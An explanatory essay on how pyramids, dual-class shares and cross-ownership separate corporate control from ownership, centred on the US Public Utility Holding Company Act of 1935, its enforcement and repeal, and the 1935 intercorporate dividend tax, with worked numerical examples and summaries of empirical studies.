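# Laws and index rules that dismantled or limited the gap between corporate control and ownership

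## How can someone control a company while owning little of it, and what would count as reducing that gap?

Each share in a company usually carries one vote at shareholders' meetings and an equal claim on the profits, so someone with a tenth of the shares has a tenth of the votes and a claim to a tenth of the profits. Several legal devices break this proportion, allowing a person or a family to control a company, or dozens of companies, after putting up a small part of the capital. Governments have tried to abolish or restrain these devices since the 1930s, first in the United States, then in occupied Japan, and later in Korea, the European Union and Israel. In 2017 some firms that compile stock indexes, the lists of companies that many investment funds copy, began excluding companies whose shares carry unequal votes.

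Control rights are the share of a company's votes that a person can cast or direct. Cash-flow rights are the share of its profits that reaches that person through all chains of ownership. The wedge is control rights minus cash-flow rights, in percentage points. A company's controller is the person, family or body that makes its decisions. Minority shareholders are the owners of the shares that the controller neither holds nor directs, even though together they often own most of the company.

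Votes matter because shareholders elect the directors, who appoint the managers and decide what to do with the company's money, including money invested by shareholders who lost the vote. At Meta, the parent of Facebook, founder Mark Zuckerberg has over 60% of the votes, according to an advocacy paper, *Oligarchs Take Over Corporations Fact Sheet* (2026), and about 12% of the equity (the shareholders' capital), according to an interview on the podcast The Voice of Corporate Governance. The gap is at least 48 percentage points. New companies still adopt share structures like Meta's. The AI company Anthropic's filing for a public share sale creates five classes of common stock and offers only one, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

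A shareholder can control a company while owning little of it through unequal voting rights, pyramids, or cross-ownership among affiliates. *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity* (Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis 2000) shows that any of the three can give a shareholder complete control with cash-flow rights as close to zero as the shareholder likes. A law that bans only one of these devices therefore leaves the others available.

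### Pyramids, and how to count votes through them

A pyramid is a business group (several companies under one controller) in which a top company controls companies that control further companies. Suppose a woman owns 50% of company A, A owns 50% of B, B owns 50% of C, and C runs the business. Her votes choose A's directors, who decide how A votes its shares in B, and B's directors decide how B votes its shares in C. Nobody can outvote her at any level, and one extra share at each level would make her half a strict majority.

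If C pays out $100 million and each company passes on all it receives, B gets $50 million, A gets $25 million and she gets $12.5 million. Her cash-flow rights in C are therefore 12.5% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), and a fourth tier would halve them to 6.25%. The pyramid lets her control a business with $800 million of equity using $100 million of her own. Outside investors supply another $100 million in A, $200 million in B and $400 million in C. A and B are holding companies because they do little except hold controlling stakes.

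A shareholder seldom needs half of a company's shares to control it. Kandel, Kosenko and colleagues (2013) point out in *The Great Pyramids of America* that a 20% stake is often enough, because most small shareholders do not vote. One Delaware court accepted that a holder of 17% could count as a controller. Control can also run through a chain of companies. In the late 1990s, Li Ka-shing's family in Hong Kong owned 35% of Cheung Kong, which owned 44% of the group's main operating company, so the family's share of the operating company's profits was 15.4%. In the same decade, Canada's Hees-Edper group stacked more than 500 corporations in 16 tiers.

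Multiplying the stakes along the chain gives a person's share of the profits but not their control over votes, because a holder of 50% of A directs all of A's shares in B, not half of them. Researchers mostly use the "weakest link" convention, under which a person's control rights in the bottom company equal the smallest voting stake in the chain. The woman at the top of A, B and C therefore has control rights of 50% in C and a wedge of 37.5 points. The Li family has control rights of 35% and a wedge of 19.6 points.

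The convention spread after La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1998) used it in *Corporate Ownership Around the World* to trace the ultimate owners of large companies in 27 rich economies. They treated a company as controlled if an unbroken chain of stakes above 20% led up to someone. Any such cut-off occasionally misclassifies a company. Peter Munk, who founded the mining company Barrick Gold and was its chairman and chief executive, had 79.7% of the votes and 7.3% of the capital in a holding company that owned 16.3% of Barrick. Because that stake is below 20%, Barrick has no controller under the test, though La Porta and colleagues remark that Munk evidently controlled it.

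Edwards and Weichenrieder (2004), in *How Weak Is the Weakest-Link Principle?*, object that the convention has no theory behind it. It gives a score of 25% both to an owner with 26% of a company that holds 25% of another and to an owner with 90% of such a company, though the second owner clearly has firmer control. They prefer indices of voting power, which count how often a shareholder's votes turn a losing side into a winning one. On these indices, a block's power depends on how the other shares are divided. Against two others with 35% and 20%, a 45% holder has exactly a third of the power, since any two of the three can win. Against 55 holders of 1% each, the same 45% has about 80% of the power on one common index and all of it on another. This disagreement between indices is one reason the simpler convention has survived, even though it did not perform well in a later test on the share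 values of German companies (Edwards and Weichenrieder 2009, *Control rights, pyramids, and the measurement of ownership concentration*). A small fall in the wedge, such as from 20 points to 17, may therefore be an artefact of the measure, though a fall from 38 to 10 is probably meaningful.

### Loops and unequal votes

Circular shareholding, or a loop, is a chain of at least three affiliates in which the last owns shares in the first. Besides a small personal stake, the controller votes the shares that the affiliates hold in one another, a large block bought with the companies' own money.

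Dual-class shares can separate control from ownership within a single company. Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder holds 10 with ten votes each, and the public holds 90 with one vote each. The founder then casts 100 of the 190 votes, or 52.6%, while owning 10% of the equity, a wedge of 42.6 percentage points. Ten to one is the usual ratio in the US, and Bebchuk and Kastiel (2019) calculate in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* that it lets a founder keep a majority of the votes with as little as 9.1% of the equity. The founder would need 20% at four to one and a third at two to one. US exchanges don't cap the ratio, and the ride-hailing company Lyft chose twenty to one.

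Some company charters guarantee a shareholder a fixed percentage of the votes instead of setting a number of votes per share. Ford's charter gives the founding family 40% of the votes regardless of how much equity it owns. Bebchuk and Kastiel report that the family's equity fell from 12% in 1956 to 1.78% in early 2015, while its share of the votes stayed at 40%. Over 80% of the dual-class controllers they studied could go below 10% of the equity and still be sure of keeping control.

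A common clause widens the wedge between a founder's votes and her equity as she sells, because it converts high-vote shares into ordinary ones when they pass to an outsider. In the study, 92% of the controlled dual-class companies had such a clause. A founder who owns 40 of 100 shares has 87% of the votes if her shares carry ten votes each and the rest carry one. If she sells half of her shares with their votes intact, she drops to 43.5% and can be outvoted. With the clause, she keeps 71.4%. Her equity falls from 40% to 20%, but the wedge grows from 47 percentage points to 51.4.

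Controllers also combine the devices. Around 1990, Sweden's Wallenberg family held 40% of the votes and some 20% of the equity in Investor, its main holding company. Investor in turn held about 95% of the votes in the appliance maker Electrolux, with less than 7% of the equity. Measured by the smallest voting stake in this chain, the family controlled 40% of Electrolux's votes. Its share of Electrolux's profits was at most about 1.4% (20% of 7%).

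### What lawmakers objected to

Two complaints recur in the history of these reforms, and they call for different remedies. One concerns minority shareholders. A controller with a small stake bears little of the cost of a bad decision and may benefit privately from it, such as through a generous salary or a contract that favors another company she owns outright.

Bebchuk and colleagues show how quickly a controller's incentives worsen as her share of the equity shrinks. Suppose an asset is worth $100 million, of which $95 million is profit for all shareholders and $5 million is a perk that only the controller enjoys. If she owns half the equity, keeping the asset is worth $52.5 million to her (half of 95, plus 5), so she will sell if the company is offered more than $105 million. If she owns a tenth, keeping it is worth $14.5 million to her, but she would receive only a tenth of any price,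 so she refuses every offer below $145 million. She therefore turns away a buyer who could make the asset worth $140 million, and the minority shareholders lose the gain. Her minimum price is 5% above the asset's current value in the first case and 45% above it in the second. This distortion grows faster as her stake shrinks, so a fall in equity from 10% to 5% does more harm than a fall from 30% to 25%.

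Bebchuk and colleagues name two restraints on these potential costs: the law, and the controller's reputation with the investors she will want to raise money from again. Defenders of dual-class shares add that it may be worth protecting a gifted founder from impatient shareholders. Bebchuk and Kastiel reply that talent does not remove the incentives a small stake creates, so even people who trust the founder should want a minimum on her stake. They also collect studies from several countries in which a wider gap between control and ownership is associated with lower company value and fewer takeovers. The findings are fairly consistent in direction, but most are correlations, and companies that choose such a gap may already differ from others. The legal restraint has loosened in Delaware, the leading state for American incorporations. In *Controllers Unbound*, Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) expect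 the state's recent changes to raise controllers' private benefits, cost public investors more than the controllers gain, and make controlled companies more common.

The other complaint is that a few people control too much of the economy, and it would stand even if minority shareholders were content. President Franklin Roosevelt, who came to office after the collapse of the Insull utility group, warned Congress in 1938 against private power that grows "stronger than their democratic state itself". Samsung, the largest Korean group, accounted for about a seventh of the country's GDP when Kandel and colleagues wrote. Ordinary competition law is poorly suited to this problem because it deals with one market at a time, and a group may span dozens. The case for such groups is strongest in poor countries, because a group can supply its own companies with capital, managers and reliable partners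 where courts, banks and labour markets work badly. Critics usually reply that these advantages fade as the economy develops, but the group and its lobbying power remain.

Hamdani, Kosenko and Yafeh (2020) argue in *Regulatory Measures to Dismantle Pyramidal Business Groups* that better treatment of minority shareholders cannot cure extreme monopoly power or political influence, so the two problems should be treated separately.

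### Three measures of success

A rule against the gap can therefore succeed or fail on three measures. The simplest is whether the device is gone, meaning that the group has fewer tiers of companies, no ownership loops or a single class of shares. Officials can count these features, and laws usually target them directly. The count alone is weak evidence that the gap has narrowed, because a family can comply with a rule against pyramids by merging its companies into one with shares that carry ten votes each, and may own no more of the business than before.

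A change in the wedge between a shareholder's votes and equity is a better guide to the position of minority shareholders, but it can also mislead. If a family with 10% of the equity goes from 60% of the votes to 35%, the wedge halves from 50 percentage points to 25, but the family still controls the company if the other shareholders are small and scattered.

The measure that best fits Roosevelt's worry is whether the controller ended up directing less capital. It is also the hardest to interpret, since researchers usually approximate it by the groups' share of stock-market value or of all corporate assets, and that share can rise simply because a group's products sell well.

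A buyout affects these measures differently. Suppose the founder with 10% of the equity and 52.6% of the votes runs a company whose equity is worth $400 million, and pressure from a new law leads her to buy the public's 90% for $360 million. She now holds every share, so the wedge falls from 42.6 points to zero. The minority shareholders have been paid, and if the price was fair, their complaint is gone, but she still runs the same business. Controllers in Israel did much the same after a 2013 law limited the tiers of a pyramid. They bought out the outside shareholders of many subsidiaries, and as Hamdani and colleagues put it, "the same family continues to control the same businesses".

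She still had to find the $360 million. If she used her own cash, she has that much less to direct elsewhere, and Hamdani and colleagues liken the Israeli buyouts to a one-time tax on the owner's wealth. If she borrowed it, she now controls lenders' money instead of shareholders' money. Lenders are better protected, because they have first claim on the company's cash and their contracts limit what she may do. But the wedge compares votes with shares of profit and doesn't count debt, so it would be zero even though she directed $400 million of business with $40 million of her own.

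## How did the United States break up its utility pyramids, and did investors gain?

The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 required a federal agency to break up the pyramids that controlled most American electricity and gas companies. The work took until the early 1950s, by which time the tall pyramids were gone. The companies that became independent seem to have run better afterwards. Whether investors gained is less clear, because utility shares fell on news that Congress was likely to pass the Act.

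### The groups around 1930

Electric companies began as local businesses, each serving one town under a franchise. During the 1920s larger groups bought so many of them that the number of generating companies fell from about 4,300 to 1,600. Pérez-González (2014), in *The 'Death Sentence,' Organizations, and Firm Performance*, gives several reasons. High-voltage lines let one power station serve several towns, and many small companies lacked engineers and access to capital. Buyers also found it cheaper to take a controlling stake than to merge, because each town and state had its own contract with its utility. The buyers were holding companies that borrowed heavily. Most were new, with 41 of the 57 operating in 1935 dating from 1922 or later.

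Nineteen groups controlled 90% of the country's electricity-generating companies by 1930, according to Kandel and colleagues. The 40 largest holding companies accounted for an estimated 89% of electricity output in 1931. One large group, Electric Bond and Share, had more than 150 subsidiaries in 16 states, arranged in at least seven layers. Its stakes in the five big holding companies directly beneath it ranged from 17.5% to 46.8%. A congressional investigation found some local utilities with more than ten companies stacked above them.

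In many utility groups, small investors rather than a family owned the top company. Its managers controlled the group with little of their own money in it, so their cash-flow rights could be close to zero.

State regulators set a utility's prices to cover its costs plus a permitted profit, so a holding company could gain by overcharging a utility it controlled. Suppose its engineering arm does $2 million of work for the utility and bills $3 million. If the regulator accepts the bill, customers pay the extra million through their rates and the holding company keeps it. If the regulator refuses, the utility takes the loss, part of which falls on its minority shareholders. Most state commissions had no authority over the holding companies, which were often in another state.

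Debt made the pyramids fragile. A holding company's income came largely from the dividends of the companies below it, and it used them to pay interest on its own bonds. Suppose a utility pays $10 million in dividends, its parent owns half the shares, and the parent owes $4 million a year in interest. The parent receives $5 million and has $1 million left for its own dividend. If the utility cuts its dividend by 20%, the parent receives $4 million and the company above it gets nothing. After a 30% cut, the parent cannot cover its interest, even though the utility is still profitable. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith called this "reverse leverage".

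The third-largest utility group in the industry, run by the Chicago magnate Samuel Insull, collapsed in the early 1930s. Its companies had been supporting one another financially, so they failed together. Many more utility holding companies went bankrupt over the next six years.

### The fight over the Act

The Federal Trade Commission had been investigating the utility industry since 1928. After nearly seven years it concluded that utility holding companies had so far done the public more harm than good, and it recommended that Congress tax or prohibit them. Section 11 of the bill that reached Congress in 1935, which holding-company executives called the "death sentence", would confine each group to one region and simplify its structure.

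The House of Representatives dropped section 11 from its version of the bill under pressure from the industry. Pérez-González recounts that the section became law only after a scandal over how the holding companies had funded their lobbying campaign. They had paid for it with money from their operating utilities, which could recover such costs from customers.

### What the statute required

The *Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935*, as printed with later amendments by the House Committee on Financial Services (2004), opens with a list of harms that includes control "exerted through disproportionately small investment", which is close to a definition of the gap between control and ownership. The Act gave the job of dealing with these harms to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator Congress had created a year earlier.

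The law counted any company with 10% or more of the votes in an electric or gas utility as a holding company, along with any company that had 10% of the votes in such a holding company. The same test applied at every level up the chain. It was stricter than the 20% cut-off that La Porta and colleagues later used, under which Electric Bond and Share's 17.5% stake would not have counted as control. Because the test measured votes, a group could not avoid it by holding a few shares with many votes each.

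A company above 10% could ask the SEC to declare that it had no control, and a good-faith application suspended its obligations until the SEC decided. The SEC could also name any person or company below 10% a holding company if it found a "controlling influence". That clause mattered for families because the automatic test applied only to companies, so someone who personally owned most of the company at the top of a pyramid had no automatic duty to give anything up.

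The law allowed exemptions for groups that did business essentially within a single state, for holding companies that were mainly utilities themselves and operated only in their home state and its neighbours, and for companies whose utility business was a sideline. The SEC could refuse an exemption that would harm investors, consumers or the public.

Holding companies had to register with the SEC by December 1, 1935. A company that refused could not sell securities through the mails, do business across state lines or keep a subsidiary that did. Registered companies had to file their charters, major contracts, executives' pay and up to five years of accounts. They also needed the SEC's clearance before issuing most kinds of securities or changing the voting rights of existing ones.

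Several rules addressed ways a controller could profit at others' expense. The Act barred registered holding companies from borrowing from their own utilities and, in ordinary circumstances, from selling them services. A service company within the group could still sell services to the utilities, but only at cost, which removed the profit from inflated engineering bills. The Act also banned political contributions by registered holding companies and their subsidiaries and required their lobbyists to report what they earned. These rules would have protected minority shareholders and customers somewhat even if every pyramid had remained intact.

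Section 11(b)(1) required the SEC to limit each registered group to a single "integrated" utility system, plus any businesses reasonably connected with running it. An integrated electric system was a set of plants and lines that were, or could be, physically connected and that a company could run economically as one unit. It had to lie within a single area or region and be small enough for local management and effective regulation. A group with utilities in Florida, Texas and Washington State could not meet that definition.

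A group could keep more than one system only if each additional system would lose substantial economies on its own, all the additional systems lay in one state, in adjoining states or in a neighbouring foreign country, and the combination was not too large.

Section 11(b)(2) limited the number of holding-company tiers and set a standard for the fair distribution of voting power. A holding company had to give up any subsidiary that itself controlled another holding company, so at most two holding companies could stand above an operating utility.

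That limit still allowed a large gap between control and ownership. In the earlier example, a woman controls company C through a chain of 50% stakes in A and B. If C were a utility, A and B would be the two permitted holding companies, so the pyramid would comply with its wedge of 37.5 points intact.

The standard went further than the limit on the number of holding companies. It required the SEC to ensure that no company in a group "unduly or unnecessarily" complicated its structure or distributed voting power unfairly among security holders. The SEC could therefore remove a second holding company that served no purpose, even if the limit allowed it. It could also act against unequal voting rights, and Kandel and colleagues note that it tried to stop group companies from issuing non-voting shares. Without these powers, a group that had to give up tiers might have replaced them with dual-class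 shares.

A company had one year to comply with an order, and the SEC could allow one more. If the company still had not complied, the SEC could ask a federal court to enforce the order. The court could take possession of the company and all its assets, appoint the SEC as trustee, and have the assets sold. Companies could avoid this by proposing their own plan, which the SEC would approve only if it was "fair and equitable" to the people it affected.

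### From enactment to compliance

The holding companies fought even the requirement to register with the SEC. They registered after the Supreme Court upheld the registration rules in March 1938, in a case the SEC had brought to make Electric Bond and Share register. The SEC invited the companies to submit voluntary plans for complying with section 11, but in those plans they mostly argued for keeping their existing holdings, however scattered.

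In 1940 the SEC stopped relying on persuasion and opened formal proceedings against the largest groups. It ordered one of them, the North American Company, to divest everything outside one integrated location. North American appealed, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld section 11. By 1952, about 17 years after Congress passed the Act, compliance was almost complete.

The delay probably helped investors in one respect. An immediate break-up would have put a large part of the industry's shares on the market during the Depression. Most of the divestments came in the 1940s instead, when the economy was far stronger.

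### What became of the groups

In the typical case Pérez-González describes, the top company ceased to exist in its pre-1935 form. The group kept its largest connected system, often under one holding company. It gave shares in the more distant utilities to its shareholders or sold them to the public, and it sold or liquidated smaller assets.

Distributing shares works differently from a buyout. Suppose company A must give up B and distributes its B shares to its own shareholders. The woman who owns half of A receives half of A's 50% stake, which is 25% of B. She was already entitled to 25% of B's profits, so her cash-flow rights do not change, but her control rights fall from 50% to 25%. The 25-point wedge between the two disappears. If B then distributes its shares in C, she ends up with 12.5% of both C's votes and its profits.

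In a distribution, the controller pays nothing and receives only direct ownership of what was already hers. She loses control and any private benefits that came with it. The buyouts that followed Israel's limit on tiers also closed the gap between control and ownership, but they left the same families in charge. Distribution reduces the capital a controller directs only if her remaining stake is too small to dominate the company. A 25% stake is probably large enough to dominate when the other shareholders are scattered, but a 12.5% stake is less likely to be.

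The SEC counted 759 divestitures by 1950. To study how these affected business groups, Kandel and colleagues built a data set from Moody's manuals, which were annual directories for investors. They started with a list of the 200 largest American nonfinancial corporations from a 1932 book by Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means. They traced each company's owners upward and its subsidiaries downward at six dates between 1926 and 1950, which gave them 2,743 companies. They treated a subsidiary as public if its parent held less than 95% of it, and counted a set of companies as a business group if one ultimate owner controlled at least three public companies. The figures here come from the 2015 version of their working paper, four years before the published article.

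Utility-focused groups that survived to 1950 had shrunk from an average of four tiers in 1940 to two, one holding company and the operating companies beneath it. The Act's numerical limit allowed one more tier. The discretionary standard may explain the difference, since a group confined to one region had little business reason for a second holding company. The new tax on dividends between companies also made extra tiers expensive.

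Kandel and colleagues then compared the companies that left groups with a list of restructurings under the Act from the SEC's annual report for 1951. Between 1937 and 1950, 104 public companies left American business groups of all kinds, and 34 of them, about a third, were on the list. When private subsidiaries are included, the list accounts for 149 of 900 departures, or a sixth. Because the totals include departures from railway and manufacturing groups that the Act did not cover, these shares do not mean that two-thirds of the utilities left for other reasons.

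The list also shows that the Act affected some groups with wide interests. Twelve groups disappeared between 1940 and 1950, and in five of them, including the Morgan and Mellon groups, more than a third of the public companies were on the list. A listed company might have left its group even without the Act. But the number of companies in utility groups fell faster once enforcement had begun, which is consistent with the Act having had an effect.

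The clearest evidence comes from the operating companies. Pérez-González collected reports that 291 electric utilities, with 94% of the industry's assets, had filed with the Federal Power Commission, and looked up who owned each utility in 1935. Ownership data for 1955 were available for 213 of them.

| Companies stacked above the utility | Share of utilities, 1935 | Share of utilities, 1955 |
|---|---|---|
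| None (independent) | 14% | 59% |
| One | 21% | 38.5% |
| Two | 28% | 2.3% |
| More than two | 36% | 0% |

The Act clearly succeeded on the first measure, the number of tiers. It also did well on the third, because far fewer utilities belonged to any group, though the table does not show how much capital the remaining groups controlled.

The wedge between control and ownership is harder to judge. Kandel and colleagues found that direct stakes between companies averaged about 70% of the common shares across all their groups. With stakes of that size, the top company in a four-tier group would receive 34% of the bottom company's profits (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), compared with 70% in a two-tier group. Going from four tiers to two would cut its wedge from about 36 points to zero. The true gaps before the Act may have been larger, because the calculation leaves out preferred shares and lesser classes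 of common stock. Electric Bond and Share's stakes were also well below the average.

### Did investors gain?

Mahoney (2012), in *The Public Utility Pyramids*, studied how share prices responded to the Act's progress through Congress. This kind of event study assumes that a share's price reflects what investors expect it to earn, so the price change when a bill unexpectedly advances or stalls is an estimate of how investors thought the bill would affect them.

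Utility shares fell on news that made the Act more likely and rose on news that made it less likely. This was to be expected for the top holding companies, which stood to lose control of their subsidiaries, but the subsidiaries' shares moved the same way. If the holding companies had mainly been draining money from their subsidiaries, the subsidiaries' shares should have risen when the Act became more likely. Mahoney concludes that the subsidiaries' public shareholders had benefited from having a controlling shareholder.

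That reading is reasonable, but the Act did much more than cut the tie between subsidiary and parent. It put the financing of these groups under federal supervision and risked forcing the sale of large blocks of utility shares in a weak market. Its progress also signalled how hostile Washington was likely to be to private utilities in general. Any of these effects could have lowered a subsidiary's share price, even if its parent had been exploiting it. Investors in 1935 were also guessing about a break-up that did not begin in earnest until 1940.

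Pérez-González studied utilities before and after the break-up. In 1937 and 1939, before the SEC enforced section 11, utilities in groups produced 25% more than independent ones from the same inputs and charged prices 23% lower. But those with four or more companies above them were no more productive than independents, which suggests that any benefit of belonging to a group faded as the pyramid grew taller. These differences alone don't show the effect of belonging to a group, because the two kinds of utility may have differed from the start.

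To get around this problem, the study uses geography. Section 11 forced scattered groups to let utilities go whether those utilities were good or bad, so Pérez-González calculated the share of each group's utilities that lay more than 500 miles from the top company in 1935. Utilities in the most scattered third were 2.9 times as likely to be independent by 1955 as those in the least scattered third. The study then estimates how changes in performance between 1937–39 and 1955–60 relate to the part of the move to independence that geography predicts.

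The estimated gains are large. Independence raised the return on assets, before interest and tax, by 3 to 4.2 percentage points, against an industry average of 9.3%. It cut the share of electricity lost before reaching customers by 2.2 points, from a typical level of about 11%. Output from the same inputs rose by 25% to 35%, though the margin of error is wide and the true gain could be below 10%. Dividends also rose, but overhead costs did not, so the groups' shared management had apparently saved little. The productivity gains came from utilities that had already been efficient inside their groups, while inefficient ones became more profitable but no more productive.

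The method assumes that utilities in scattered and compact groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, and there is some reason to doubt this. Electric Bond and Share, for instance, controlled utilities in Florida, Texas and Arizona. These states grew quickly after the war, and a utility in a fast-growing market may improve under any owner. Controlling for company and state characteristics removes part of the rise in output but not the gain in productivity, so this explanation is less likely but still possible.

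Some groups had challenged the Act in court, arguing that a break-up would cause severe economic losses. Utilities that left those groups became more profitable and productive than the ones that stayed, and they charged lower prices. Prices at independent utilities as a whole did not change systematically. The groups that went to court therefore seem to have been protecting income at their customers' expense.

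The case that they had also exploited minority shareholders is weaker because it rests mainly on the rise in dividends, which could simply reflect higher profits. The 2014 draft named both consumers and minority investors as likely victims, but the summary of findings in the revised version, *Organizational Form and Firm Performance* (Pérez-González 2015), mentions only consumers.

Both studies can be right because they make different comparisons. Mahoney compares utilities facing the Act with the same utilities if Congress had rejected it. Pérez-González compares utilities that became independent with others that stayed in groups, all of them subject to the Act. Suppose the Act's general burdens cut every subsidiary's value by 10%, and independence then added back 6 points. An independent utility would be worth 4% less than without the Act, and one still in a group 10% less. Share prices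 would fall on news of the Act, but independent utilities would still be worth more than those in groups.

The groups' engineers and access to capital were worth most while the industry was young, and may have been worth little by the 1950s. Investors in 1935 could have been right about a parent company's value at the time but underestimated how well a utility would manage without one 20 years later.

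An investor who sold after the bad news in 1935 lost money. Investors who kept shares in a utility that later became independent probably did better than those whose utility stayed in a group. Neither study adds up the dividends and share values that a typical utility shareholder had received by 1955, so the studies do not establish that investors as a whole gained from the break-up. There is stronger evidence that the utilities themselves ran better.

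### Repeal

Congress repealed the Act in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, although Kandel and colleagues later wrote that it "remains in force". Critics had argued for years that it shielded managers from takeovers and stopped utilities from expanding into other regions and industries. Its replacement, the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 2005, is much weaker. It gives federal and state regulators access to the companies' books, but it does not limit the number of tiers or require a group to stay within one region.

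The repeal also ended the federal ban on political contributions by these companies, which made direct contributions by electric utilities legal in 30 states. Van Orden (2022), in *Easing Restrictions to Corporate Influence*, compared those states with the others before and after the change. Regulators in the 30 states then authorized higher returns for utility shareholders, which customers pay for through their rates. If the repeal caused this, the ban had limited the utilities' political influence, which was one of the things Roosevelt had objected to.

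The pyramids have not come back since the Act was repealed in 2005. In 2019, Kandel and colleagues still described groups built from tiers of partly owned listed companies as virtually absent from the United States. Large utility holding companies are common, but they usually own all the common shares of their operating companies, so the top company's share of the votes matches its share of the profits. The Act can't explain the absence of partly owned tiers since its repeal, but the tax on dividends between companies, which Congress also introduced in 1935, still makes them costly.

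## What ended the American pyramids outside the utilities?

The 1935 Act applied only to electricity and gas companies, but pyramids also controlled railways, oil companies and makers of chemicals and metals. Of the 26 business groups that Kandel and colleagues found in 1932, only eight had utilities as their main business. Companies in groups of all kinds held 55.2% of the country's non-financial corporate assets that year. Their share was still 45.4% in 1940, according to the published version of the figures, which Hamdani and colleagues reproduce. By 1950 it had fallen to 9.3%.

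Researchers disagree about the cause. Morck (2005), in *How to Eliminate Pyramidal Business Groups*, attributes much of the pyramids' disappearance to a tax on dividends paid between companies. Bank and Cheffins (2010), in *The Corporate Pyramid Fable*, argue that the tax was too small to matter and that pyramids outside the utilities were already rare. Kandel and colleagues, who include Morck, conclude that several laws worked together. Their explanation fits the dates best, but the evidence can't show how much each law contributed.

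### What disappeared

There were 28 groups in 1940. By 1950, twelve had gone and two had split off from existing groups, which left 18. The number of companies in groups fell from nearly 1,000 to about 330. Family-controlled groups fell from ten to five, and groups whose top company had scattered shareholders fell from 18 to 13. The Du Pont and Rockefeller families still had groups in 1950, as did the telephone company AT&T and the Pennsylvania Railroad.

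The study counts only groups with at least three public companies. A family that controlled three and bought out the minority shareholders of one would therefore drop out of the count while still running the same businesses. Bankruptcies and takeovers could also remove a group. The fall from 45% to 9% shows that groups with several partly owned companies became rare, but it probably overstates how much capital the old controllers stopped directing.

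The 1935 Act also reached further than the number of utility groups suggests. The Morgan group was the largest, with revenues of about 6.5% of GDP in 1932. It had interests from coal to car-making, but 235 of its 317 companies were utilities. So were 60 of the 98 companies in the Mellon group. Neither group survived to 1950. According to Kandel and colleagues, the Act accounted for about a third of the public companies that left groups. They did not weight those departures by assets, so the Act could account for well over a third of the fall in the groups' share of assets.

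### How the dividend tax worked

The federal income tax of 1913 covered dividends that one company received from another, and Congress exempted them in 1918. Opponents of holding companies narrowly failed to end the exemption in 1934. Congress then cut it to 90% of the dividend in 1935 and to 85% in 1936. Bank (2013) argues in *When We Taxed the Pyramids* that the main purpose was to discourage holding companies. The other reason Bank gives is that Congress had just introduced higher tax rates for companies with larger profits, which a big company could have avoided by splitting itself into small subsidiaries.

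A company that received a $100 dividend owed tax on $15 of it, because the other 85% was exempt. The corporate tax rate was 15% for all but small incomes, so the company paid $2.25. The rate rose to 16% in 1938, raising the tax to $2.40.

The tax applied each time a dividend moved up from one company to the next. At a tax rate of t, the top company received (1 − t)^n of the original dividend after n steps, and the tax took the remaining 1 − (1 − t)^n. At 2.25%, the tax took 6.6% over three steps. Kandel and colleagues put the rate at about 14% by the early 1940s, which would take 36.4% over three steps.

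The woman who controls company C through 50% stakes in A and B received $12.5 million when C paid out $100 million. If A and B each pay a 14% tax on the dividends they receive, B keeps $43 million of its $50 million, A receives half of that and keeps $18.5 million, and she gets about $9.2 million. Outside shareholders in A and B also receive less. An individual who directly owns C's shares avoids both rounds of the tax, so the shares are worth more to the public than to B. This gives B a reason to sell them or distribute them to its own shareholders.

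The 14% figure may be too high. If only 15% of a dividend is taxable, taking 14% of the whole dividend would require a corporate tax rate of about 93%. Wartime taxes on excess profits reached that level, but the ordinary corporate tax never did. A 50% corporate tax would take 7.5% of the dividend at each step and 20.9% over three steps, which is still about three times the burden of the late 1930s.

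According to Kandel and colleagues, from 1942 a parent company paid no tax on a subsidiary's dividends if it held at least 85% of the shares. Congress also made it cheaper to give up a subsidiary by removing the capital gains tax a parent owed when it liquidated one.

The tax would have had less effect if groups could still have filed consolidated returns, in which a parent and its subsidiaries report their income as a single company and dividends among them cancel out. Congress had required such returns during the First World War and made them optional in 1921. It later charged groups extra for filing them, and by 1934 it had withdrawn the option from most groups, though not from railways. Bank reports that Congress restored the option in 1942 and dropped the last penalties for using it in 1964.

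### Did controllers respond to the tax?

Morck argued in 2005 that the tax and its companion measures quickly broke up the large American groups, and that almost none were left by the end of the 1930s. The later data contradict this timing, showing that the number of groups rose from 25 in 1937 to 28 in 1940.

Bank and Cheffins used SEC filings to test for a quick response to the tax. Among the 1,736 companies registered at the end of 1935, they found 424 cases in which another company held at least 10% of the common shares. If the tax had made such stakes unprofitable, many of the holders should have sold within a few years. By the end of 1938, only 40 had sold enough to stop reporting. In 1936, the year with the most selling, about 80% of the stakes did not change, and the figure rose to 84% in 1937 and 88% in 1938. Over the three years, holders increased their stakes 72 times and reduced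 them 128 times.

The most likely reason is that the tax was small. In 1937 it came to 0.57% of all companies' net profits, and to 0.92% for companies with at least $100 million of assets. An official committee on economic power concluded in 1941 that the tax's effect had been "rather negligible".

This is good evidence against a rapid break-up, but it covers only the years when the tax took little more than 2% at each step. Bank and Cheffins doubt that companies would have reacted later, because the Second World War disrupted the economy. But most of the groups that disappeared did so in the 1940s, when the tax was higher.

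The evidence from that decade is suggestive. Dividends between companies peaked as a share of all dividends in 1935 and fell to almost nothing by the late 1940s, although corporate profits were by then two and a half times their 1929 level. Groups' average stake in their public companies rose from 66% in 1940 to 75% in 1950, and many stakes passed the 85% needed for exemption. The average number of tiers in surviving groups also fell, from 2.8 to 2.2.

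Each of these changes has other possible explanations. The dividend figures come from tax statistics, so the rules on consolidated returns affect them. Most groups lost the right to file such returns in 1934, which would have brought many dividends paid within groups into the statistics just before the 1935 peak. When groups regained that right in 1942, some of these dividends would have dropped out again, even if companies kept paying them.

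A controller could also keep the pyramid and have its companies pay lower dividends. In the model in *Business groups, insolvency and tax policy* (2013), changing the dividend payout is an alternative to dismantling the group and has similar effects. Lower dividends between companies are therefore weak evidence that control had changed hands.

A parent's average stake in its subsidiaries can rise without the parent buying any shares. A parent with 90% of one company and 42% of another has an average stake of 66%. If it sells the 42% stake, its average rises to 90%. The sale reduces what the parent controls, but the parent may have sold for reasons unrelated to the exemption.

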